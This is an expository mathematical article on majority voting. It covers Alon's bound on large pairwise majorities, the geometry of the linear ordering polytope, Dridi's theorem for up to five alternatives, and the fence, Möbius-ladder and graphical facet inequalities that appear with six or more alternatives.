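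For the positive half, each arrow gets a weight. A random ranking agrees with half the total weight on average, and Alon shows that some ranking always does better, by at least 1/(16√n) of the total. The arrows between an alternative and a randomly chosen group rarely balance, just as the numbers of heads and tails in m coin tosses usually differ by something like √m. Alon uses this imbalance to find two groups, Z and C, for which the arrows from Z to C outweigh those from C to Z by at least 1/(8√n) of the total weight. Ranking Z above C and otherwise ordering at random gains half of that on average.

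This gives a good ranking for each set of weights, but we need one electorate that works for every arrow. Alon sets up a game in which one player picks an arrow and the other picks a ranking. The second player wins if the ranking agrees with the arrow. If we use the first player's probabilities as the weights, some ranking wins with probability at least 1/2 + 1/(16√n), whatever those probabilities are. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, a single mixture of rankings then does at least this well against every arrow, and this mixture is the electorate. For 100 alternatives, every pairwise winner gets at least 50.6% of the vote. A sample of about 1,024 n log n voters is enough to keep half of the advantage on every arrow.

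The same averaging that ruled out three voters on eight alternatives gives the limit in the other direction. Suppose no ranking agrees with more than a fraction β of a tournament's arrows. Each voter then supports at most that fraction of the arrows, so the average majority share over all the arrows is at most β, and therefore so is the smallest.

It remains to find tournaments in which β is close to a half. Toss a fair coin for the direction of each arrow. Any particular ranking will agree with about half the arrows, and de la Vega proved in 1983 that even the best of the n! rankings does only slightly better. With probability approaching 1 as n grows, it agrees with at most

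n(n−1)/4 + b n^(3/2)

arrows, where b is a constant. Dividing by the n(n−1)/2 arrows gives a fraction of about 1/2 + 2b/√n. In almost every large tournament, then, at least one majority must be nearly a tie, no matter who votes.

In a Paley tournament the averaging bound is exact. With 43 alternatives, the best ranking agrees with 543 of the 903 arrows, or 60.1%. For any two arrows, some relabelling of the alternatives carries the first to the second while preserving all the results. An electorate made up of the best ranking and its relabelled copies therefore gives every arrow a share of exactly 543/903. This is above the 3/5 that a majority of five voters requires, yet no five voters can produce the tournament. So with five voters, unlike with three, a tournament can exceed the required share and still be impossible to produce.

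Alon took the question from Gil Kalai, who asked whether McGarvey's theorem holds for voting rules other than simple majority, such as rules that give some voters more weight. In *Social Indeterminacy* (2004), Kalai proved that it does for a broad class of rules that treat the alternatives alike and never count extra support against an alternative, as long as each voter has little enough power.

Alon's bound helps specify a level of voter power low enough for the theorem to hold. If we draw voters at random from the mixture of rankings, each voter is slightly more likely than not to support any given arrow. When no voter has much influence and the electorate is large, the results are nearly certain to match the arrows on every pair at once. *On Shapley Values and Threshold Intervals* (2025) measures a voter's power by the Shapley value, which is the chance of casting the deciding vote when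 the voters join a coalition in random order. The theorem holds if every voter's value is at most e^(−C√n log n), for some constant C. It is not known whether it still holds when voters have more power than this.

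## The linear ordering polytope, solved up to five alternatives

The majority shares that some electorate can produce form a geometric solid called the linear ordering polytope. For up to five alternatives, a short list of inequalities describes it completely.

### Rankings as points

To turn a ranking into a point, choose a direction for each pair and write 1 if the ranking agrees with it and 0 if it does not. With three alternatives, the directions A over B, B over C and C over A give these lists:

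| Ranking | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| BCA | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| CAB | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ACB | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| BAC | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| CBA | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each list gives the majority shares of an electorate in which everyone has that ranking. The shares of a mixed electorate are the average of its voters' lists. In the 11-voter example, five copies of (1, 1, 0), four of (0, 1, 1) and two of (1, 0, 1) average to (7/11, 9/11, 6/11).

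The linear ordering polytope is the set of all such averages, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. A table of shares therefore comes from some probability distribution over rankings exactly when its point lies in the polytope, as Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues (2017) explain in *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows*. If the shares are ratios of whole numbers, the weights can be too, and a common denominator of the weights then gives a number of voters who could produce the table, though that number may have to be large.

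Each pair of alternatives has one coordinate, so there are n(n−1)/2 in all. Many papers use two per pair, one for p(A,B) and one for p(B,A), and add the equation p(A,B) + p(B,A) = 1. This gives the same polytope in a space with twice as many dimensions as necessary.

### A cube with two corners cut off

With three alternatives, the three shares, each between 0 and 1, define a cube whose eight corners are the tournaments. Six corners are rankings. The other two, (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0), are the unanimous cycles and lie at opposite ends of the cube. Cutting off each of these two corners along the plane through its three neighbours leaves the polytope. Each cut adds a triangular face, and each of the cube's six square faces loses one corner and becomes a triangle, so the polytope has 6 vertices and 8 triangular facets. It is a slightly squashed octahedron, with every ranking opposite its reverse.

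For larger n, a picture no longer helps, so the same ideas need definitions. A valid inequality is a linear inequality that every point of the polytope satisfies. It is enough to check the rankings, since an average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers averaged. The points where a valid inequality holds with equality form a face. A vertex is a face with one point, and a facet is a face with one dimension fewer than the polytope. Doignon and Rexhep (2015), in *Primary Facets of Order Polytopes*, recall the classical result that the facet inequalities together describe a full-dimensional polytope exactly, and that every linear description must include all of them.

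The corners of each face are also the rankings that tie for best in some linear ordering problem, the search for the ranking that agrees most with a table of pairwise weights. Cameron, Charmot and Pulaj (2021), in *On the Linear Ordering Problem and the Rankability of Data*, work through four tables for three alternatives. If the weights favour A over B, B over C and A over C, ABC is the only best ranking, and the face is a vertex. If they favour A over the others but not B over C or C over B, ABC and ACB tie, and the face is the edge between them. Equal weights around a cycle make ABC, BCA and CAB tie, and the face is one of the triangles made by the cuts. If every pair has equal weights in both directions, all six rankings tie, and the face is the whole solid.

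No electorate of rankings can reach the corners that the cuts removed, but *Matrix Rationalization via Partial Orders* (Totschnig, Vasishta and Vetta, 2024) shows how less decisive voters could. Suppose a voter prefers A to B and has no opinion about C. If this voter answers arbitrarily whenever C comes up, the answers can be A over B, B over C and C over A. Totschnig and colleagues measure a voter's indecision by the largest set of alternatives among which the voter has no preferences, which here has two members. If this set is allowed to be large enough, voters can produce any table, since a voter with no preferences can give any answers. They prove that finding the smallest size that allows a given table is NP-complete, even when every share is 0 or 1, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

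### The triangle inequality

In each row of the table above, the three digits sum to 1 or 2. A sum of 3 would mean that the ranking contained the cycle, and a sum of 0 that it contained the reverse cycle. Averaging over the voters gives

1 ≤ p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A) ≤ 2.

This is the triangle inequality, and it holds for any three alternatives, however many others there are. The lower half is just the upper half for the cycle in the other direction. Since p(C,A) = 1 − p(A,C), it can also be written as

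p(A,C) ≤ p(A,B) + p(B,C),

which looks like the rule that one side of a triangle is never longer than the other two together. The reason is easy to see from a single voter. Anyone who ranks A above C has to put B somewhere, and wherever it goes, it is below A or above C.

For n = 3, the triangle inequality and the range conditions (every share lies between 0 and 1) give all eight facets. A pollster who reports that 70% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 65% prefer C to A has therefore made a mistake, asked different people about different pairs, or asked people whose preferences do not form rankings.

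### What the shares reveal about the voters

The shares in the 11-voter example sum to exactly 2, so their point lies on a facet. Since no ranking scores more than 2, every voter must score exactly 2 and so have the ranking ABC, BCA or CAB. The three pairwise results then determine how many voters have each ranking. Only the ABC voters do not rank C above A, so there are 11 − 6 = 5 of them. Similarly, there are 11 − 7 = 4 BCA voters and 11 − 9 = 2 CAB voters.

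The pairwise shares usually do not determine the distribution of rankings. With three alternatives, Sprumont shows that they do so exactly when the point lies on the polytope's boundary. There are six rankings to weight, but the three shares and the total of 1 give only four equations, so an interior point leaves two degrees of freedom. For example, every share is 1/2 at the centre, which can arise if half the voters rank ABC and half CBA, or if half rank ACB and half BCA. A gets half the first places in both electorates, and the other half go to C in the first and to B in the second.

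Condorcet's sixty voters show that this can matter for who wins. A had the most first places, but the following electorate has the same three majorities:

| Ranking | Condorcet's voters | Another electorate |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 23 | 15 |
| BCA | 17 | 27 |
| CAB | 10 | 8 |
| ACB | 0 | 10 |
| BAC | 2 | 0 |
| CBA | 8 | 0 |

Here B has the most first places, with 27 against 25 for A and 8 for C, so pairwise results alone cannot determine the plurality winner. They do determine how many voters rank ABC, BCA or CAB. The three pairwise shares sum to 1 plus the fraction of voters with one of these rankings, so any sixty voters with these majorities include exactly fifty with one of these rankings.

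The same ambiguity limits attempts to find groups of voters from pairwise data. In *Uncovering latent consensus in heterogeneous populations*, Aledo, Domínguez and colleagues (2026) look for a small number of weighted rankings that reproduce a table of pairwise shares. In their example, A beats each of B, C and D with a share of 0.9, B and C tie, and both beat D with a share of 0.9. They split this into 50% ABCD, 40% ACBD and 10% DCBA. But 40% ABCD, 50% ACBD and 10% DBCA give the same table and score equally well by their criterion. A 10% group that ranks D first and A last is one possible explanation, but even if that group exists, the table does not show how it ranks B against C.

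### How much of the solid is cyclic

The three planes through the cube's centre parallel to its faces divide it into eight smaller cubes, one for each tournament. Two of the tournaments are cyclic, and the cuts remove most of their cubes. The original cube has volume 1, and each of the two cuts removes a pyramid of volume 1/6, so the polytope has volume 2/3.

For the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A, each share exceeds 1/2 by some amount, and the three excesses can sum to at most 1/2. The points that satisfy this form a smaller pyramid, with volume (1/2)³/6 = 1/48. The two directions together have volume 1/24, and

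(1/24) / (2/3) = 1/16.

So cycles take up 6.25% of the realisable shares. This is the chance of a cycle if all points of the polytope are equally likely. The impartial anonymous culture also gives 6.25% for large electorates, although it favours points near the centre.

### Longer cycles

Suppose k alternatives form a cycle in which each beats the next. A voter's ranking can agree with at most k − 1 of these k pairwise results, because a ranking that agreed with all of them would be cyclic. The shares of voters who agree with each result therefore sum to at most k − 1, so the smallest majority is at most (k−1)/k.

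The limit is reached when k voters rank the k alternatives in the order of the cycle, each starting one place later than the previous voter. Each voter breaks only the arrow from their last choice to their first, and each arrow is broken by exactly one voter. Every share is then (k−1)/k, which is 2/3 for three alternatives, 3/4 for four and 90% for ten. No fixed supermajority short of unanimity can therefore rule out cycles for every number of alternatives. With n alternatives, a rule that accepts a pairwise result only when the share is above (n−1)/n does prevent cycles, but with five alternatives it already requires more than 80%.

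This bound adds nothing to the triangle inequalities. For the cycle through A, B, C and D, draw the diagonal between A and C. The two triangles give

p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A) ≤ 2

p(C,D) + p(D,A) + p(A,C) ≤ 2.

In the sum of the two lines, the diagonal contributes p(C,A) + p(A,C) = 1, so the other four shares sum to at most 3. A cycle of k alternatives splits in the same way into k − 2 triangles with k − 3 diagonals, which gives the bound 2(k−2) − (k−3) = k − 1. Doignon and Rexhep state that, in general, the sum of two inequalities for distinct proper faces never defines a facet. A complete description can therefore omit the inequalities for cycles of more than three alternatives.

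If all four shares in the four-way cycle are 3/4, the two triangles limit p(C,A) and p(A,C) to at most 1/2 each. A and C must therefore tie, and so must B and D. These ties occur in the four-voter example ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC.

### The centre, and McGarvey's theorem again

McGarvey's theorem, that every tournament can arise from an electorate of rankings, has a geometric proof that doesn't need pairs of voters. The proof starts by showing that the polytope has dimension n(n−1)/2, the number of coordinates. Suppose every ranking satisfied some linear equation. If A and B are next to each other in a ranking, swapping them changes only the digit for that pair, so the equation can still hold only if that digit's coefficient is zero. Any two alternatives are neighbours in some ranking, so all the coefficients are zero and no such equation exists. Cameron and colleagues credit the result to Grötschel,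 Jünger and Reinelt, who studied the polytope in the 1980s as a tool for the linear ordering problem.

The centre, where every share is 1/2, is the average of all n! rankings, since half of them put A above B for any pair A and B. If the centre lay on a facet, the facet's inequality would hold with equality on average over the rankings. No ranking can violate the inequality, so it would hold with equality for every ranking. All the rankings would then satisfy a linear equation, which is impossible. So the centre lies in the interior, with a small ball of realisable points around it.

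A tournament specifies only which shares are above 1/2 and which are below. For any tournament, the ball contains points that meet these conditions, including some with rational coordinates. Actual electorates can produce these rational points, which proves the theorem.

Each of McGarvey's couples has an average of 1 on one pair of alternatives and 1/2 on every other pair, which shows how to move away from the centre of the polytope. Alon's result on large majorities measures how far one can move towards any tournament before leaving the polytope.

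### Dridi's theorem

The triangle inequalities and the range conditions are necessary for every n. *Sur les distributions binaires associées à des distributions ordinales* (Dridi 1980) proves that they are also sufficient if and only if n is at most 5. To find out whether a table of shares is possible for five alternatives, one therefore only has to check the range conditions on ten shares and the triangle inequalities on ten sets of three, rather than search for weights on 120 rankings.

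Suppose p(A,B) = 0.8 and p(B,C) = p(C,D) = p(D,A) = 0.7. The triangles containing both A and C require p(A,C) to lie between 0.5 and 0.6, and those containing both B and D require the same of p(D,B). No triangle contains both pairs, so by Dridi's theorem any combination of values in these ranges is realisable.

It also follows that, with up to five alternatives, every table of close results, with all shares between 1/3 and 2/3, is realisable, because any three such shares sum to between 1 and 2. This includes the table that gives every arrow of a chosen tournament a share of exactly 2/3.

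The inequalities describe a solid that contains the polytope, and the two are equal only if every corner of the solid is a ranking. Proving this is the hard part of the theorem. For n = 3, the picture of the cube shows that it is true. For four and five alternatives, the works that Dridi cites suggest a proof that uses the theory of partial orders, which rank some pairs and leave others open. These works include papers by Dushnik and Miller and by Hiraguchi on the dimension of an order, which is the smallest number of rankings whose unanimous agreements are exactly that order.

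The connection is clearest for tables in which every share is 0, 1/2 or 1. If such a table satisfies the triangle inequalities, its unanimous pairs form a partial order, because p(A,B) = 1 and p(B,C) = 1 imply p(A,C) = 1. If that order has dimension two, two rankings agree with it on all the unanimous pairs and disagree with each other on all the remaining pairs, so an electorate split evenly between them produces the table. For example, if everyone prefers A to B and C to D, and the other four pairs tie, an even split between the rankings ABCD and CDAB produces the table.

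Every partial order on at most five alternatives has dimension at most two, so some electorate can produce each table of this kind. Orders of dimension three first appear with six alternatives, and one of them gives a table that satisfies every triangle inequality but cannot be produced by any electorate. It violates a fence inequality. This explains why the boundary falls between five and six alternatives, but it does not fully prove the result for four and five, because an extra corner might have shares such as 1/3.

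There are n(n−1) range conditions and two triangle inequalities for each set of three alternatives, and all of them define facets when n is at least 3. As an independent check, the last column gives the totals that Doignon and Rexhep report from computed descriptions of the polytope.

| n | Vertices | Dimension | Range conditions | Triangle inequalities | Facets of the polytope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
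| 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 24 | 6 | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| 5 | 120 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The two kinds of condition account for every facet, as the theorem requires.

### One problem under several names

Totschnig and colleagues trace the question of which shares are realisable to Guilbaud and the economist Jacob Marschak in the 1950s. Dridi cites several works by Guilbaud, including a talk on a difficulty in the theory of risk, from a Paris colloquium in May 1952, and *Préférences stochastiques* (1970).

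Marschak came to the polytope through the study of individual choice. People don't always choose the same way when offered the same two options again. Block and Marschak (1959), in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, considered a person whose utilities vary at random. If ties have probability zero, the person's utilities on each occasion rank the options, and the probability of choosing A over B is the total probability of the rankings with A above B. One person's choice probabilities then obey the same restrictions as an electorate's majority shares, so psychologists often call the polytope the binary choice polytope.

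A related problem, in which the data include choices from larger sets as well as from pairs, is easier. With three alternatives, the probability of choosing A from A and B minus the probability of choosing A from all three is the probability of the ranking CAB, so it can't be negative. Block and Marschak wrote down conditions of this kind for any number of alternatives, and Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that they are sufficient. Bouyaux (1990), in *Préférences et rationalité stochastiques*, presents this result alongside the geometric approach to pairs, which he credits to McFadden and Richter in 1970. Data on pairs alone lack much of the information that Falmagne's conditions require.

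Marschak had conjectured that the triangle inequalities were sufficient for pairs. Michael Cohen and Falmagne refuted this in a 1978 manuscript that was not published until 1990. In *Mixtures of order matrices and generalized order matrices* (1977), Megiddo had treated the problem as one about averages of tables of zeros and ones. In 1980, Dridi found the exact number of alternatives up to which the conjecture holds. Researchers in optimisation who studied the linear ordering problem later reached some of the same inequalities independently, including the fence inequalities, as *Weighted graphs defining facets* (2008) notes.

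Fishburn's (1992) survey, *Induced binary probabilities and the linear ordering polytope*, uses both the psychologists' and the optimisers' names for the problem in its title. By then the search had moved to conditions for six or more alternatives. Gilboa (1990), in *A necessary but insufficient condition for the stochastic binary choice problem*, found a family of conditions that includes Cohen and Falmagne's, and showed with a single counterexample that neither his conditions nor an earlier set of Fishburn's was sufficient.

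## Inequalities that appear with six or more alternatives

With six alternatives, majority shares can satisfy every triangle inequality even though no set of voter rankings could produce them. Call the alternatives a₁, a₂, a₃, b₁, b₂ and b₃, and call an a and a b with the same number partners. Suppose a poll finds that 55% of voters prefer each a to its partner and 5% prefer each a to each of the other two b's. Voters split evenly between any two a's and between any two b's. Each entry below is the share of voters who prefer the row to the column.

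| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 55% | 5% | 5% |
| a₂ | 5% | 55% | 5% |
| a₃ | 5% | 5% | 55% |

Six alternatives form 20 sets of three. Twelve of these sets contain a pair of partners, such as a₁, b₁ and a₂, and there the shares around the cycle are

p(a₁,b₁) + p(b₁,a₂) + p(a₂,a₁) = 0.55 + 0.95 + 0.50 = 2,

which is exactly the limit. In the other eight sets the sum is 1.5. The majorities also contain a four-way cycle, because a₁ beats b₁, b₁ beats a₂, a₂ beats b₂ and b₂ beats a₁. Its shares sum to 3, the most that a four-way cycle can reach.

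No electorate can produce this table, though. The three partner shares sum to 1.65 and the other six entries sum to 0.30, a difference of 1.35. The 3-fence inequality limits this difference to 1:

[p(a₁,b₁) + p(a₂,b₂) + p(a₃,b₃)] − [p(a₁,b₂) + p(a₁,b₃) + p(a₂,b₁) + p(a₂,b₃) + p(a₃,b₁) + p(a₃,b₂)] ≤ 1.

To prove the inequality, we only need to check single rankings. A voter gets one point for each a ranked above its partner, and loses one point each time an a is ranked above a b other than its partner. If the voter ranks a₁ above b₁ and a₂ above b₂, the higher of a₁ and a₂ is above both b₁ and b₂, so the voter loses a point. The voter loses a point in this way for every pair of a's ranked above their partners.

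| a's above their partners | Points lost, at least | Score, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |

No voter can score more than 1, so the average over an electorate can't either.

### The same arrows with weaker majorities

By McGarvey's theorem, some electorate must produce the poll's pattern of arrows and ties. Six voters are enough:

- b₃ a₁ b₁ a₂ b₂ a₃
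- b₃ a₂ b₂ a₁ b₁ a₃
- b₂ a₁ b₁ a₃ b₃ a₂
- b₂ a₃ b₃ a₁ b₁ a₂
- b₁ a₂ b₂ a₃ b₃ a₁
- b₁ a₃ b₃ a₂ b₂ a₁

Each a beats its partner by four votes to two and loses to each of the other two b's by five to one, and all other pairs tie. The a's do better than in the poll against both their partners (67% instead of 55%) and the other b's (17% instead of 5%). If the partner shares stay at 55%, the fence inequality implies that the a's six shares against the other b's must average at least 0.65/6, or about 10.8%. An electorate can reach this limit if 65% of its voters divide evenly among the six rankings above and the other 35% divide evenly among b₂ b₃ a₁ b₁ a₂ a₃ and the five rankings formed by renumbering its partner pairs.

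A table can violate the fence inequality without containing a cycle. If we lower the partner shares in the poll from 55% to 45%, every b beats every a, and there is no cycle. The total is 1.35 − 0.30 = 1.05, which is still above the limit of 1, so this table is impossible too.

The reason is easiest to see in a more extreme table, where each a ties with its partner b and no voter prefers an a to any other b. This is the table from the previous section that comes from a partial order of dimension three. Each voter can rank at most one a above its partner, because ranking two that way would force the voter to prefer one of those a's to the other's partner, which the table rules out. The shares of voters who rank each a above its partner therefore sum to at most 1, so the three shares cannot all be a half.

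### Larger fences

The same argument works for any number k of pairs. A voter who ranks m of the a's above their partners loses at least m(m−1)/2 points, and m − m(m−1)/2 is never more than 1. This gives the k-fence inequality:

Σ p(aᵢ,bᵢ) − Σ p(aᵢ,bⱼ) ≤ 1,

where the first sum is over the k pairs of partners and the second is over all i and j that differ. Cohen and Falmagne found it while refuting Marschak's conjecture, and Grötschel, Jünger and Reinelt (1985), in *Facets of the linear ordering polytope*, found it independently. The name comes from a drawing with the a's in an upper row and the b's in a lower one. Each a has an arrow down to its partner, and each b has arrows up to all the other a's.

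Optimisers usually write the inequality without minus signs. Since −p(a,b) = p(b,a) − 1, an equivalent form is that a ranking agrees with at most k² − k + 1 of the k² arrows in the drawing. For the 3-fence, the limit is seven of nine, and the nine shares in the poll exceed it with a sum of 7.35.

With k = 2, the fence is the four-way cycle, whose inequality is the sum of two triangle inequalities. For k ≥ 3, every fence inequality defines a facet. Grötschel and colleagues proved this by comparing rankings that satisfy the inequality with equality. The argument for the 3-fence is short if we use one coordinate per pair. We need to show that any linear equation that holds for every ranking scoring exactly 1 is a multiple of the fence equation.

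- The ranking b₁ b₂ a₃ b₃ a₁ a₂ scores 1, and it still does if a₁ and a₂ change places, or b₁ and b₂. The coefficients for those two pairs must therefore be zero. The same goes for any other two a's or two b's.
- If a₁ is above its partner and no a is above any other b, the left side of the equation is just the coefficient of p(a₁,b₁). That coefficient must equal the constant on the right, c, and so must those of p(a₂,b₂) and p(a₃,b₃).
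- If a₁ and a₂ are above their partners and a₁ is also above b₂, the left side is c + c plus the coefficient of p(a₁,b₂). The sum must again be c, so this coefficient is −c. The other five follow in the same way.

The first step fails for k = 2, because a₁ and a₂ are never next to each other in a ranking that scores 1.

Larger fences exclude tables that smaller ones allow. Suppose there are four pairs, the partner shares are 40%, the other a-over-b shares are 4%, and every other comparison is a tie. Any three of the pairs give 1.20 − 0.24 = 0.96, which is within the limit of 1, but all four give 1.60 − 0.48 = 1.12, which exceeds it.

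Grötschel and colleagues also showed that a facet for n alternatives remains a facet for any larger number of alternatives. The 3-fence inequalities therefore belong in the complete description for every n from 6 up. This contradicted V. J. Bowman, who had published a supposed proof in 1972 that the triangle inequalities and range conditions were complete for every n. Bowman, working in a different field from Marschak, had made the same mistake.

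### Möbius ladders

Another proof of the 3-fence inequality uses cycles. The nine arrows of the fence form three of them:

- a₁ → b₁ → a₂ → b₂ → a₁
- a₂ → b₂ → a₃ → b₃ → a₂
- a₃ → b₃ → a₁ → b₁ → a₃

A ranking must disagree with at least one arrow in each cycle. Each arrow is in at most two of the three cycles, so a ranking must disagree with at least two arrows and can agree with at most seven. In the poll, voters would disagree with only 1.65 arrows on average.

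A Möbius ladder extends this idea to a ring of k cycles, where k is odd and each cycle shares an arrow with the next. If no arrow is in more than two of the cycles, a ranking must disagree with at least k/2 arrows. Since k is odd and the number of disagreements is whole, the ranking must disagree with at least (k+1)/2. The separate inequalities for the cycles imply only the weaker bound of k/2.

Six alternatives, now called A to F, are also enough for a ladder with five cycles:

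- A → B → C → A
- A → B → D → A
- A → E → D → A
- C → E → D → F → C
- A → F → C → A

Neighbouring cycles have A → B, D → A, E → D and F → C in common, and the last cycle has C → A in common with the first. The cycles contain eleven different arrows in total, and every ranking reverses at least three of them, so the eleven shares sum to at most 8.

To see that this restriction is new, suppose voters split evenly on the five shared arrows and all agree with the other six. Suppose also that C ties with D, E ties with F, and everyone ranks B above E and F. Every triangle inequality holds, but the shares sum to 2.5 + 6 = 8.5, so no electorate can produce this table.

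Grötschel and colleagues proved that a ladder inequality defines a facet if the cycles have length three or four, neighbouring cycles share exactly one arrow, no alternative has just one arrow in and one arrow out, and the cycles meet a restriction on which of them can have an alternative in common. They suspected that the last condition was unnecessary. Doignon and Rexhep draw a larger example in which seven cycles of length four use 14 alternatives and 21 arrows. A ranking can agree with at most 17 of these arrows.

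### A symmetry that turns fences into ladders

The eleven-arrow inequality is another form of the 3-fence inequality. Renaming the alternatives or reversing every ranking preserves the polytope's shape. In *Facets of the linear ordering polytope*, Doignon, Fiorini and Joret (2005) call some additional symmetries "strange" and credit their discovery to McLennan (1990) and Bolotashvili, Kovalev and Girlich (1999).

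One such symmetry works by choosing an alternative, say A, and having every voter exchange the part of the ranking above A with the part below it. The ranking FABCED becomes BCEDAF. If q denotes the shares after the exchange, then for any other alternatives Y and Z,

q(A,Y) = p(Y,A)

q(Y,Z) = p(Y,Z) + p(A,Y) − p(A,Z).

In the second formula, the last two terms cancel if Y and Z are on the same side of A, so the order of Y and Z doesn't change. If Y and Z are on opposite sides, their order reverses. The new shares depend only on the old shares, and every ranking becomes another ranking, so the exchange maps the polytope onto itself and facets to facets.

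Take the 3-fence in which A is the partner of B, C of E, and D of F. If we write its inequality for q and substitute the two formulas, we get the eleven-arrow ladder inequality for p. The same substitution turns the range condition q(Y,Z) ≤ 1 into

p(A,Y) + p(Y,Z) + p(Z,A) ≤ 2,

so the triangle inequalities are range conditions in disguise. Symmetries of this kind also produce the augmented fence inequalities that McLennan studied.

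### One inequality for each graph

In a fence, every pair of partners interacts with every other pair. We get many more inequalities if only some of the pairs interact. Draw a graph with one vertex for each pair of partners, and join two vertices by an edge if their pairs interact. The graphical inequality is then

Σ p(aᵢ,bᵢ) − Σ [p(aᵢ,bⱼ) + p(aⱼ,bᵢ)] ≤ α(G),

where the first sum is over the vertices and the second is over the edges. The number α(G), called the stability number of the graph, is the size of the largest set of vertices with no edge between any two of them.

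The inequality holds for every graph, and the proof is much like the one for the fence. Let S be the set of vertices for which the voter ranks the a above its partner. Each edge inside S takes at least one point off the voter's score, so the score is at most the number of vertices in S minus the number of edges inside it. Deleting one end of each of these edges leaves at least that many vertices, with no edges between them. A set with no edges has at most α(G) vertices, so the score is at most α(G).

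In a triangle graph, every two vertices share an edge, so α(G) = 1. The resulting 3-fence inequality has three positive terms, one for each vertex, and six negative terms, two for each edge. The complete graph on k vertices gives the k-fence inequality in the same way.

Koppen's 1995 theorem identifies the graphs that give facets. These are the single-vertex graph, which gives the range condition p(a,b) ≤ 1, and the connected, stability-critical graphs with at least three vertices. A graph is stability-critical if it has no isolated vertices and removing any edge increases its stability number.

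A graph must be critical because if removing an edge left α(G) the same, the smaller graph would have the same limit with fewer negative terms, so its inequality would be at least as strong. The graph must also be connected, because a disconnected graph's inequality is the sum of the inequalities for its parts. Koppen proved the harder result that these conditions are sufficient.

| Graph | Alternatives | α(G) | Does removing any edge increase α(G)? | Inequality |
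|---|---|---|---|---|
| One edge | 4 | 1 | yes | Four-way cycle, not a facet |
| Triangle | 6 | 1 | yes | 3-fence, a facet |
| Square | 8 | 2 | no | Not a facet |
| Four vertices, all joined | 8 | 1 | yes | 4-fence, a facet |
| Pentagon | 10 | 2 | yes | Möbius ladder of five four-way cycles, a facet |

The square does not define a facet, because we can remove two opposite edges and still have α(G) = 2. Its inequality therefore follows from those for the two remaining edges. The pentagon defines a facet because it has an odd number of sides. In general, a ring with an odd number of vertices gives the Möbius ladder made of that many four-way cycles. Möbius ladders with three-way cycles, such as the one on A to F, are not graphical.

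Koppen's theorem reduces the search for one large family of facets to a question about connected stability-critical graphs, which mathematicians have studied since the 1960s. Doignon and colleagues doubt that these graphs can be fully classified, but they can be partly classified by their defect, which is the number of vertices minus 2α(G). Only the single edge has defect 0, and the graphs with defect 1 are the rings of odd length. Those with defect 2 all come from the complete graph on four vertices by replacing edges with paths of odd length. Lovász proved in 1978 that for each higher defect, all the graphs can be built in the same way from a finite set of starting graphs.

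### Weighted fences

We can also change how much each pair of partners counts. In a reinforced fence, a voter gains t points instead of one for each a above its partner, and still loses one point for each a above another b. With m of the a's above their partners, the score is at most tm − m(m−1)/2. This is largest when m is t or t + 1, so

t Σ p(aᵢ,bᵢ) − Σ p(aᵢ,bⱼ) ≤ t(t+1)/2.

The inequality defines a facet for k ≥ 3 pairs when t is between 1 and k − 2. The first new case has eight alternatives, with k = 4 and t = 2. Suppose the four partner shares are 65%, the other twelve a-over-b shares are 17%, and all other pairs are tied. The triangle sums are at most 0.65 + 0.83 + 0.50 = 1.98. The fence total is 1.95 − 1.02 = 0.93 for three pairs and 2.60 − 2.04 = 0.56 for four. These are all within their limits, but the reinforced total is 5.20 − 2.04 = 3.16, which exceeds its limit of 3.

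Several people found this family independently. Leung and Lee named the inequalities in *More facets from fences for linear ordering and acyclic subgraph polytopes*, and Suck published them in 1992. Gilboa's conditions from the 1980s include them as special cases, though Gilboa didn't single them out.

Doignon and colleagues generalized both the reinforced fences and Koppen's inequalities by giving each vertex of a graph a whole-number weight. The weights multiply the partner shares, and the limit becomes the largest value, over all sets of vertices, of the set's total weight minus the number of edges inside it. If every weight is 1, the limit is α(G) and the inequality is Koppen's. If the graph is complete and every weight is t, the inequality is a reinforced fence.

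We can test whether a weighted graph gives a facet by listing the sets of vertices that reach the limit and writing one equation for each, with the coefficients of the vertices and edges as unknowns. For any weighted graph with at least three vertices, the inequality defines a facet exactly when these equations have only one solution. In the triangle graph, the sets that reach the limit are the three single vertices and the three pairs. The single vertices fix the vertex coefficients at 1, and the pairs then fix the edge coefficients at −1, as in the facet proof for the 3-fence. The square doesn't give a facet, because only its two pairs of opposite vertices reach the limit, and two equations can't determine eight coefficients.

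If a weighted graph gives a facet, then replacing each weight with the vertex's number of neighbours minus that weight also gives a facet. In the complete graph on four vertices, every vertex has three neighbours, so weights of 1 become 2. This pairs the ordinary 4-fence with the reinforced one in the example above.

### Other families, and how often they matter

Doignon and Rexhep list further families that mathematicians have proved by hand. Reinelt described the Zₖ inequalities in 1985. Goemans and Hall added the Paley inequalities in 1996, which come from the same highly balanced tournaments that were hard to produce with five voters. Fiorini derived others from nonorientable surfaces, such as the Möbius strip. *Fence facets from non-regular graphs for the linear ordering polytope* (2014) covers graphs whose vertices have unequal numbers of neighbours.

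The acyclic subgraph polytope has even more facets. It is a larger solid whose corners are all the sets of arrows without a cycle, including sets that leave some pairs undecided. In *How to Recycle Your Facets*, Fiorini shows how to turn a facet of any polytope whose corners have only coordinates 0 and 1 into a facet of this one. The linear ordering polytope is one face of the larger solid, so it satisfies all of the larger solid's inequalities, but those inequalities need not define facets of it. For example, the inequality for a cycle of four or more alternatives defines a facet of the acyclic subgraph polytope but not of the linear ordering polytope.

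For some practical problems, the extra inequalities are rarely needed. Grötschel and colleagues looked for the best ranking of up to 60 sectors in economic input–output tables, which record what industries buy from one another. In most of their problems, the triangle inequalities and range conditions alone were enough to find the best ranking and prove it optimal. These results concern optimisation over such tables, where the weights may strongly favour one order, so we can't infer from them how often pairwise choice data would violate a fence inequality while satisfying every triangle inequality.

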